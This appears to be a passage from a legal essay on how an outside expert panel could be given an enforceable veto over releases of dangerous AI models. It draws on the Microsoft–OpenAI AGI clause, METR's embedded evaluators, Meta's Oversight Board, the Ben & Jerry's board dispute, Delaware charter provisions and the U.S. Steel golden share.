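Microsoft is OpenAI's primary cloud provider and a major stockholder. For years, its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to define AGI precisely enough for a contract. He cites a 2024 report that one definition tied AGI to systems that could generate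 about $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that the revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies would appoint the experts themselves and had not named them or said what criteria the panel would use.

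The term was part of a contract between two companies with a great deal of money at stake, and either could presumably have sued to enforce it. The experts had power over that money because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights early without their agreement. But they could not block a model. If they had rejected a declaration of AGI, OpenAI could still have released the system, and the existing financial terms would have continued.

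In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they amended their agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

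That announcement does not mention the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also states that the independent panel no longer exists. They are very probably right, because the main payments and licence now have fixed end dates and no longer depend on anyone verifying AGI. The arrangement had lasted one day short of six months.

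### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's commitment to embedded evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A public promise of this kind is not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. An evaluator could enforce specific rights only after signing an agreement with the company.

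Anthropic began acting on its promise in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR promised to describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

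Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Shortly before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

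Access as extensive as METR's almost certainly rests on a contract. Under that contract, METR could sue Anthropic for breaking the terms on access or publication, and Anthropic could sue METR for leaking secrets. The public would ordinarily have no claim. None of the reported terms lets METR stop a release, so METR has less formal power than the outside boards at Meta and Ben & Jerry's, which can make some decisions under their contracts.

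UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because bank inspectors report to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR reports to the public.

Publication may still matter a lot. Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic has further to go on monitoring, and points out that insiders in corporate scandals from Equity Funding to FTX knew about the problem well before outsiders did. METR's access could shorten that delay. The review panel would need similar access, since a veto is of little use to experts who learn about a danger only after they have consented.

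Another concern is that the company may choose and pay its own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. A veto would give the company a much stronger reason to hire lenient evaluators, because a refusal could cost it billions, while a critical report might only embarrass it.

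### The auditor in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. As Anthropic describes it, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which does not commit them to follow an auditor's decisions. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. The government therefore could not use it to sue a company that failed to hire an auditor. A company that does hire one will have a separate contract with it, which either party can enforce.

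An auditor without a veto can still affect a company's decisions if the company's contract with someone else depends on the auditor's opinion. Lenders, for example, often require audited accounts with a clean opinion, and a borrower that cannot provide them may be in default. An investment contract could similarly let the investor withhold its next instalment unless a safety auditor had approved every model over the danger threshold. The auditor would only have to give an honest opinion, and the investor would decide whether to withhold the money.

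## Two outside boards with contractual powers: Meta's Oversight Board and Ben and Jerry's

At least two companies have promised by contract to let an outside board overrule management on certain questions. Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave responsibility for the brand's social mission to directors it could not choose. These boards are the closest precedents for the review panel, although neither deals with the release of AI models. The Ben & Jerry's board has also had a long fight with its owner.

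### How Meta's board is built

Meta, then called Facebook, wanted to pay for a board without employing its members. It used a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019). Meta puts money into the trust, and the trust owns a limited liability company (LLC) that runs the board. Meta said in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) that the LLC would employ the board's staff and arrange the members' contracts separately from Facebook.

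Meta announced $130 million for the trust in 2019 and later added $150 million. The Oversight Board describes these contributions as irrevocable and usable only for the trust's purpose, so Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), nobody has to contribute more, apart from an obligation in the section on the trustees' liability, so the board depends on Meta's goodwill once the money runs out.

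Meta also appoints the trustees, normally three to six of them, for a first term of two years and later terms of three. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and in the first twelve months of any term after the first. Together these periods cover half of a three-year term. A December 2025 amendment appears to have extended the second period from six months to twelve. The trustees also manage the company that contracts with the board's members, and no member's contract can end early without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member over a ruling, but it can gradually replace the trustees, who have that power.

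The Oversight Board's best protection is that Meta cannot amend the board's charter alone. An amendment needs the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The charter sets out the board's authority and is separate from Meta's certificate of incorporation. The review panel would benefit from the same rule.

### Which rulings bind Meta

Under the charter, Meta must carry out the board's decision on an individual piece of content, such as a decision to restore a deleted photograph, unless doing so could break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and issues opinions on its content policies, but these are only advice.

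Meta's promise is weaker in the trust agreement, where it commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. If the documents conflict, the June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) rank the trust agreement first and the charter third. Meta's lawyers could therefore argue that the company promised only an intention. The trustees could answer that the documents do not conflict, because a company can both intend to do something and be bound to do it. Nobody has much reason to litigate the point while following the rulings is such a small burden on Meta.

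The exception for unlawful acts would be more dangerous in a promise to the review panel. An AI company could claim that withholding a profitable model would breach its directors' fiduciary duties and therefore break the law, which would turn the exception into an unintended fiduciary out. A developer that copied Meta's wording should limit the exception to violations of statutes, regulations and court orders.

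### Why a ruling on a post is different

A judge would probably find that the Oversight Board takes away very little of the Meta directors' judgment. Employees and software normally decide whether a single photograph stays on Instagram. They make an enormous number of these decisions, and reversing one has almost no effect on the business. Meta also keeps control of its policies, so after losing a case it can change the rule for future posts.

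A ruling on a model release would take much more power from the directors, because it would decide whether the company could sell its most important new product. The directors could not avoid the effect by changing a policy the next day. In *Quickturn*, the importance of the subject was enough for the court to strike down a restriction that lasted only six months.

The Oversight Board's policy opinions are closer to a release decision than its rulings on posts are, because a policy change can affect the whole service. Meta agreed to be bound by the rulings, which each cost it little, but kept the final say on the policy opinions, which might be expensive to follow. The Oversight Board is therefore weak evidence that a company would obey an outsider when billions of dollars are at stake.

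An AI developer could still borrow parts of the design. With little legal risk, it could let an outside board make binding decisions on individual cases, such as whether to restore a suspended researcher's access to a model. It could also pay the review panel from an irrevocable trust. If the five experts were paid a combined $1 million a year, $280 million would cover their pay for 280 years even without interest, though testing and staff would add substantially to the cost. The trust would prevent the company from cutting off the panel's funding, but it would not make the panel's refusal binding.

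### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever gave up more power than Meta did. Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont ice cream company also known for progressive causes, and Unilever agreed to preserve that character to complete the purchase. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* how the merger agreement, a separate shareholders agreement and the company's articles and bylaws divided power.

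The board of Ben & Jerry's had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who elected their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of them could request a Class I director's removal. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand and allocated the company's charitable donations.

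The board could also veto any licensing or use of the trademark by the chief executive that a majority of the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand". The merger agreement stated that breaches would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction.

This division of power was much easier to defend under Vermont law than a similar contract would be in Delaware. After the purchase, Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, a form meant for companies with few owners. Vermont lets the shareholders of such a company agree to restrict the board's powers or do without a board. Unilever was the only shareholder, so Ben & Jerry's had no outside investors who could complain that the board had given away its authority. Delaware also has a close corporation form, but it excludes companies that have made a public offering of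 their stock, so Anthropic could not use it. A listed developer could perhaps put its models in a closely held subsidiary and restrict the subsidiary's board. It would have roughly Unilever's structure, including the weaknesses that the Ben & Jerry's dispute exposed.

For about twenty years, Unilever and the independent directors kept their disagreements private. By its own account, the board sometimes prevailed on commercially important matters. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever agreed to keep the plant open.

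### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan how to stop distribution in the Israeli settlements there. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

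On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that promise against the wishes of the board, which told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position. The staff who ran the website answered ultimately to the chief executive, so the independent directors could not control the announcement of their own decision.

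Most of the reaction fell on Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territory, including rights to the Hebrew trademarks but not the English ones.

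The board of Ben & Jerry's voted 5 to 2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting no, and asked a federal court in New York to block the transfer. Fortune (2022) reported that Unilever replied, "The deal has already closed." In August 2022 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, despite the clause in the merger agreement, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

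An AI company could get around the review panel in the same way. It could license the model to a partner, or sell the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an affiliate, and let that company release the model without having promised the panel anything. The panel's contract would have to cover transfers as well as releases. It should also require notice before any transfer, so that the panel has time to go to court before the deal closes.

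Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled the 2022 lawsuit that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, though it could refuse her choices on reasonable grounds. Under a later amendment, it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on other help for them. The directors won money for causes they supported but did not get the trademark rights back.

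### How the independent directors lost their seats

The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that its refusal was reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again. It claimed that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements about Israel and had threatened to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said it did this because the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

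Unilever finished separating its ice cream business in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's now belongs to The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in which Unilever kept a 19.9 per cent stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight board members had gone and that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

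Magnum defended the changes partly by accusing Mittal of serious misconduct, according to CFO Brew (2026). In March 2026, Mittal sued Unilever for defamation over what she called a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

In the main lawsuit, the former directors asked for an injunction to stop Magnum from appointing a new board. Magnum argued that they had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, because only the chief executive could do that (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)). If that is right, the company could sue its owner only with the agreement of a chief executive whom the owner appoints.

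Judge P. Kevin Castel largely accepted the argument about standing on 21 August 2026. *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) reports that he dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another. He found that the merger agreement set out the board's powers "exhaustively" and that they did not include suing on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the same agreement gave the board. The dismissed claims included those over political statements, so the board lost them without a ruling on whether Unilever was entitled to silence it.

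Part of the case continues. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed settlement payments. A court could therefore still decide that Magnum had no right to impose the term limits, but the directors have lost their seats in the meantime.

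The review panel's contract should avoid both problems by providing money for the experts' lawyers that the company cannot cut off, and by fixing the experts' terms and qualifications so that the company cannot disqualify them with a new bylaw. It should also let the experts enforce the veto in their own names. Unilever's lawyers wrote detailed provisions on what the independent directors could decide, but those provisions were of limited use because the directors could not take most of their claims to court.

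### The argument that guardians do double harm

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, use the dispute as a warning to AI companies and their investors. They call people in the independent directors' position "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for a social mission and answer only to themselves. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

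Critics of such arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but add that guardians may also go too far. A company cannot easily reward guardians for success, since nobody can measure "benefiting society" the way they can measure profit, and investors cannot replace guardians who overreach. Guardians may therefore harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

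Fried and Reiter say the independent directors cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value and drew it into years of litigation. The directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territory, but Zinger, a licensee whose rights could expire, became an owner who can sell there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. They prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians.

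They know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and they concede that such an arrangement might work for decades or even indefinitely. They take no position on whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were fully protected from investors.

### How much of it applies to a safety veto

The evidence that the boycott harmed investors is weaker than it first appears. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results in that period, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the headline they cite for that mentions a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor, not the boycott. The boycott clearly cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated that cost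 from the effects of its other troubles.

Defenders of the independent board use similar evidence to argue the opposite. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) blames a fall of roughly 25 per cent in Magnum's stock on the decision to treat the brand's voice as expendable, though the stock price proves little either way. Some Magnum shareholders have also questioned how the company will preserve the board's independence, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), which shows that not all investors want such boards removed.

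The claim that the directors defeated their own mission has a better basis, but it depends on what Unilever did next. Zinger gained permanent rights because Unilever transferred them over the board's objection. If the directors' veto over the trademark had held, his licence would have expired in 2022, so a defender could reasonably conclude that they had too little power. Fried and Reiter might answer that sensible guardians consider how their opponents will respond, and they suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their own power. That criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to write a stronger veto.

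The subject of the veto matters too. The Ben & Jerry's board had a broad mission that could evolve. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the company's historical mission and its promise to be nonpartisan, while the board maintained that it was acting within its responsibilities. The review panel's job would be much narrower. It could refuse only models that the company itself had placed above the danger threshold, and it could not adopt new causes or speak for the company. The panel's experts could still stretch the word "danger" to cover harms such as job losses or political bias, so the contract should list the harms they may consider.

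When the product is dangerous, investors also lose money for a different reason. Unilever's stockholders paid for a political position that many of them rejected, while the AI company's stockholders would be paying to avoid a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians who advance their mission at investors' expense may be working as intended. The main question about a safety veto is therefore whether a refusal would make people safer.

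Their warning that engineers may take an abandoned project to another company, and that competitors without guardians will rush into profitable areas a guarded company gives up, does apply here. Suppose the panel refuses a model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one two months later. The refusal has cost the company about $1.3 billion in revenue and delayed the danger to the public by two months. That delay could be valuable if software makers used it to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, but it would be worth much less if nobody outside the company knew about the danger. The panel should therefore have the right to warn the authorities when it refuses a model.

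Fried and Reiter's remedy is harder to apply. They expect that investors would not remove guardians when humanity was at risk, partly because most investors would not object to caution then. But stockholders might honestly disagree with the panel about the danger, and $2 billion of revenue a quarter would give them a strong financial reason to disagree. The company could instead let an independent arbitrator remove an expert for bad faith, a conflict of interest or acting outside the panel's mandate. That would answer the complaint that guardians are accountable to nobody, without giving the decision to the people who would profit from the release.

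## Vetoes written into the charter or attached to a special share

Magnum disqualified three independent directors of Ben & Jerry's by changing the company's bylaws. A Delaware AI developer could better protect its review panel by putting the veto in its charter, which ranks above the bylaws and cannot be amended by the board alone. Section 141(a) also allows the charter to make exceptions to the rule that the board manages the business, so a veto there avoids the main objection to a veto in a contract.

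### What the statute lets a charter do

Under Section 141(a), other people take over the board's powers and duties only "to such extent" as the charter provides. A charter can therefore transfer one kind of decision, such as whether to release hazardous models, and leave everything else with the board. The recipient can apparently be an organisation, such as a nonprofit run by the five experts. Directors must be natural persons, but Section 141(a) refers only to a "person or persons" when it describes who can receive the board's powers.

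Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit the powers of the corporation, its directors and its stockholders, provided the limits are not "contrary to the laws of this State". Under this section, a charter can take a power away from the board without giving it to anyone else.

Section 102(d) allows most charter provisions to depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". The charter must state clearly and explicitly how those facts affect the provision. A written refusal by five experts is a determination by a body, so a charter can make the company's freedom to release a model depend on it.

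### Two cases on the charter exception

The Delaware Supreme Court applied the exception to a dispute at the supermarket company Giant Food. The Cohen and Lehrman families each held a class of voting stock that elected two of the four directors. In 1949 the stockholders unanimously amended the charter to create a third class with a single share, which had a par value of $10. The share paid no dividends, but its holder could elect a fifth director to break ties. The company issued it to its lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who elected himself.

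Danzansky first broke a tie in October 1964, when the board made him president by three votes to two over the opposition of the Lehrman directors. Jacob Lehrman then sued. Relying on *Abercrombie* and *Field*, he argued that the other directors had unlawfully delegated their duties to an arbitrator. Herrmann (1966), in *Lehrman v. Cohen*, rejected the argument because the stockholders, rather than the directors, had delegated the power, and had done it through the charter, as Section 141(a) allows. He also held that a share can carry votes without any real economic interest in the company.

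This reasoning removes much of the difficulty that *Field* creates for the review panel. But Danzansky sat on the board and had one of its five votes, while the panel's experts would sit outside the board and could overrule every director. His promotion also shows that a neutral party can later take a job at the company, so the panel's rules should bar its members from doing so.

A later case went further because the charter removed a power from the board. Jones, a clothing company, offered $20 a share for the shoe company Maxwell in 2004 and asked Maxwell's stockholders to remove the directors by written consent. Maxwell's charter set the record date, which determines who may sign, as the day the company received the first consent. Maxwell's directors chose an earlier date and argued that this provision was invalid, since the statute gives boards the power to set the date and does not add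 "unless the charter provides otherwise".

In *Jones Apparel Group, Inc., and MSC Acquisition Corp., v. Maxwell Shoe Company* (2004), Strine, then a vice chancellor, enforced the charter. He held that a charter may vary a section of the statute that does not expressly allow it, unless the change violates a mandatory rule of Delaware law. He also rejected the theory that a charter can give a board's power to someone else but cannot eliminate that power.

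His ruling would help a PBC answer the objection that Section 365(a) contains no exception for charters. The challenger would still have to show that the balancing rule is mandatory and that the veto contravenes it.

### A clause for the review panel

A charter clause for the panel might read, in plain words:

> Neither the company nor any business it controls shall release an AI model above the danger threshold, or transfer such a model to anyone else, without the review panel's prior written consent. Schedule A of this charter defines the threshold and the word "release", and names the laboratory that decides whether a model is above the threshold. Schedule B states how the five members of the panel take office, leave it and vote. The panel may refuse consent only because of a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and its silence does not count as consent.

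The clause limits what the company may do and makes the limit depend on an outside determination, so it relies on Sections 102(b)(1) and 102(d) together. A challenger would need to identify a mandatory rule that the clause breaks, which would be difficult because the statute has no section on product releases. *Quickturn* is a serious problem for a contractual veto but much less of one here, since Strine read the decision as resting partly on the fact that the restriction was not in the company's charter.

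The challenger's better argument is that a record date is a minor procedural matter, while the release of the company's main product is central to its business. Strine did compare the seriousness of different restrictions, but he was looking for conflicts with Delaware law, and Section 141(a) expressly provides that a charter may transfer even important powers. A court would probably uphold a clear charter veto over releases.

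The schedules need to be part of the charter itself. The software company N-able made parts of its charter subject to a separate agreement with its lead investors. Laster refused to allow this in the Delaware case *Seavitt v. N-able* (2024), because the parties could have amended the agreement among themselves, in effect changing the charter without a vote of the other stockholders.

A reference to "the danger threshold in the company's safety policy" would cause a similar problem, and a more immediate one if the board can amend the policy, because it could then raise the threshold on the day the panel refuses. But a detailed technical threshold in the charter would soon be out of date, and changing it would take a stockholder vote. The draft above therefore defines the threshold in the charter and has a named laboratory apply it. The laboratory's finding is the kind of outside fact that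 Section 102(d) permits a charter to rely on.

A charter veto also reduces the fiduciary problem. Strine noted that a fixed rule on record dates spares the board from claims that it used its discretion unfairly. Similarly, directors who have no power to release a model without consent do not breach their duties by failing to release it. They would need no fiduciary out, because they would be obeying the charter rather than a promise of their own.

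### Would the experts take on directors' duties?

Section 141(a) transfers duties along with powers. Ernest Folk, who helped revise the statute in the 1960s, wrote that anyone who receives managerial power under the charter also receives the directors' fiduciary duties, in a passage Strine quoted. Section 102(b)(7) supports this reading because it extends the directors' protection from damages for carelessness to others who exercise the board's powers under Section 141(a), and they would hardly need that protection if they owed no duties.

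This could be worse for the panel than a risk of damages. In an ordinary corporation, the experts would owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, so a stockholder could sue them for doing their job if they vetoed a profitable model to protect people outside the company. At a PBC, they would presumably have to balance the three interests as directors do.

The draft tries to prevent this by restricting the company and giving the panel nothing to manage. Like a lender, the panel can only give or withhold consent. A judge might look past the wording, since Laster thought that the power to review is the power to decide. The charter should also give the panel's experts the protection of Section 102(b)(7), in case the judge treats them as directors. That protection does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, and Section 102(d) does not let the company make it depend on outside facts.

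### What no charter may do

The limits on charter provisions are less clear than the permission to adopt them. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel* commentary observes that Strine's approach gives companies more freedom but leaves them uncertain about which parts of the statute they may change. Strine gave two examples of clauses that had failed. One replaced annual elections with a single three-year term for all directors. The other allowed only holders of at least 25 per cent of the stock to inspect the company's records, a right the statute gives to every stockholder with a proper purpose.

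Strine left open whether a charter could take away the board's power to approve a merger or a charter amendment, which he considered far more serious than a record date. The question matters because the panel would lose its veto if the clause granting it were repealed. If the charter required the panel's consent to any change in the clause, a challenger could argue that Section 242 lets only directors and stockholders decide on amendments. In *Wagner v. BRP* (2024), Laster struck down a founder's contractual right to approve charter amendments. The panel can avoid much of this argument by becoming a stockholder, because the statute gives a class of stock an established way to block changes to its own rights.

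### A share that carries the veto

A charter can create a class of stock and give it whatever powers the charter states, and Section 102(b)(4) lets the charter require the vote of any class for "any corporate action". The company could therefore create a class with one share, issue that share to a nonprofit run by the five experts, and require the holder's consent before it releases a model above the threshold. Anthropic's Class T share and OpenAI's Class N shares are also special shares, but they mainly give their holders power over the choice of directors.

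As a stockholder, the nonprofit could ask to inspect the company's records and could sue to enforce the charter, rights the experts lack under a simple charter clause. It would also be less exposed to fiduciary claims than a body given the board's powers, because stockholders who do not control a company may generally vote as they please. The share should carry no dividends, to keep the experts independent.

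The terms of the special share need careful drafting. Giant Food could buy back its tie-breaking share for $10 if four of the five directors agreed. If the developer's board had a similar right, it could buy back the veto for a small sum and release the model immediately. The charter should also authorise only one share of the class, or the board could issue more to friendly holders and let them outvote the nonprofit. It should require the nonprofit to keep the share so that a rival developer cannot buy it.

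Creating the class normally takes a charter amendment and a stockholder vote. But many charters authorise "blank cheque" preferred stock, whose terms the board may fix by resolution, so a board with such a charter could create the panel's share quickly and without asking the stockholders. The other stockholders could object that they had never agreed to a restriction costing $2 billion a quarter, and a court could set the share aside under *Schnell* if the directors had acted to entrench themselves.

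### The government's golden share in U.S. Steel

Governments have long used a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions, to keep influence over companies they have privatised. The United States obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, a Delaware corporation, for $14.9 billion. Cravath, citing media reports, describes it as a single share of Class G preferred stock that has no economic value and that the government cannot sell or transfer.

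The share gives the government one seat on the board and a veto over a list of decisions:

- cutting the investment that Nippon promised, which Weil takes from the company's own summary
- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters or idling its plants, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)
- moving the company's legal home abroad, which was on the list that Fortune (2025) reported from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick

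These rights are in the company's charter, which is public, unlike the security agreement behind the share. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) cites two sections of Article IV(B) as the source of his powers. He used one to appoint David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board, and designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights for him.

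The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* explains that US Steel's charter requires written consent from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president. Under any other president, the consent right belongs to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to PublicSource. A developer should name an institution as the holder of its special share, since a veto that depends on one individual may work differently after that person leaves.

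The government came close to using the veto within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop production at its Granite City plant in Illinois while continuing to pay the workers. Fortune (2025) reported in September that Lutnick told the chief executive, David Burritt, by phone that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. The company reversed it within days.

Trump had claimed that this was a veto, but Burritt denied it in an interview for CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the share does not stop the company from doing what it wants, though he accepted that closing a plant would require approval. A year after the purchase, Lutnick described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out" and indicated that it had not needed to use the share, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel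 and "golden share"*.

If the Fortune account is right, a telephone call was enough because both men knew what the charter allowed. The review panel could influence engineers in the same way, leading them to add safeguards before they ask for consent. The panel could also be drawn into disputes outside its purpose. In September 2026, Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* reported that the security agreement was complicating wage negotiations at U.S. Steel and at a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs.

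U.S. Steel is weaker evidence that a panel of private experts would succeed. Nippon became the only other stockholder and had agreed to the terms, so nobody had much reason to challenge them under Delaware law. The White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* also permits the purchase only while the companies comply with the security agreement, so Nippon would risk its whole investment by ignoring a refusal. The panel would lack that remedy, and a developer that ignored it would face a lawsuit from a small nonprofit.

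### Repealing the veto under Section 242

Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board begins a charter amendment by adopting a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then vote for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it.

In the hypothetical case, the board already wants to release the model, so only the stockholders could still block a repeal of the veto. At a private company where the founders hold most of the votes, the founders could repeal a simple charter clause in a day by signing written consents. A listed company would usually have to send out a proxy statement and hold a meeting first, which would take weeks.

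The charter can require a larger majority, such as 80 per cent, and Section 242 then prevents the company from removing that requirement by a smaller vote. At a listed company with many passive investors, 80 per cent of all outstanding shares is very hard to reach, but a founder who holds 85 per cent of the votes can meet the threshold alone.

A special share gives stronger protection because Section 242 entitles a class to a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights." The panel's nonprofit would own the only share in its class, so it could block such an amendment even if every other stockholder approved.

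In litigation over Fox and Snap (2024), holders of non-voting stock claimed a class vote on charter amendments that protected officers from some damages claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim because the right to sue officers belonged to stockholders generally and was not a special right of that class. If a charter puts the release restriction in one article and creates the panel's share in another, the company could similarly argue that repealing the restriction changes no right of the share. The charter should therefore state the veto as a right of the share and expressly require the holder's vote for any change to the related definitions.

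### Ways around the class vote

A company can also get rid of a charter provision without amending its charter, by merging into another company whose charter lacks the provision. Stockholders usually vote on a merger too, but the statute does not normally give each class a separate vote.

In the 1990s, Avatex tried to replace its preferred stock with common stock by merging into a subsidiary it had created for the purpose. But the preferred stock's terms required a two-thirds vote of its holders for harmful changes to their rights "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the preferred stockholders a vote on the merger. In a 1989 case, preferred stockholders whose charter lacked such words could not block a merger. The terms of the panel's share should therefore include the same wording.

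The veto clause should also cover conversion, by which a Delaware corporation becomes another kind of company or a corporation of another state. Until 2022 a conversion required every stockholder's consent, but a majority of the outstanding voting stock is now generally enough. Without this coverage, the board and holders of a majority of that stock could move the company to Texas and adopt a charter with no panel.

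The draft clause already covers sales and licences, so the company could not get around a veto by working through a partner, as Unilever did with Avi Zinger. But the panel could do little if stockholders dissolved the company, unless the panel's special share carried a vote on dissolution.

### Limited liability companies

A Delaware limited liability company (LLC) offers more freedom than a corporation because its owners can set most of its governance by contract. It needs no board, so Section 141(a) does not apply. Under the LLC statute, the company's agreement can restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, but it cannot eliminate the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which stops a party from exploiting a gap in the contract to defeat the bargain.

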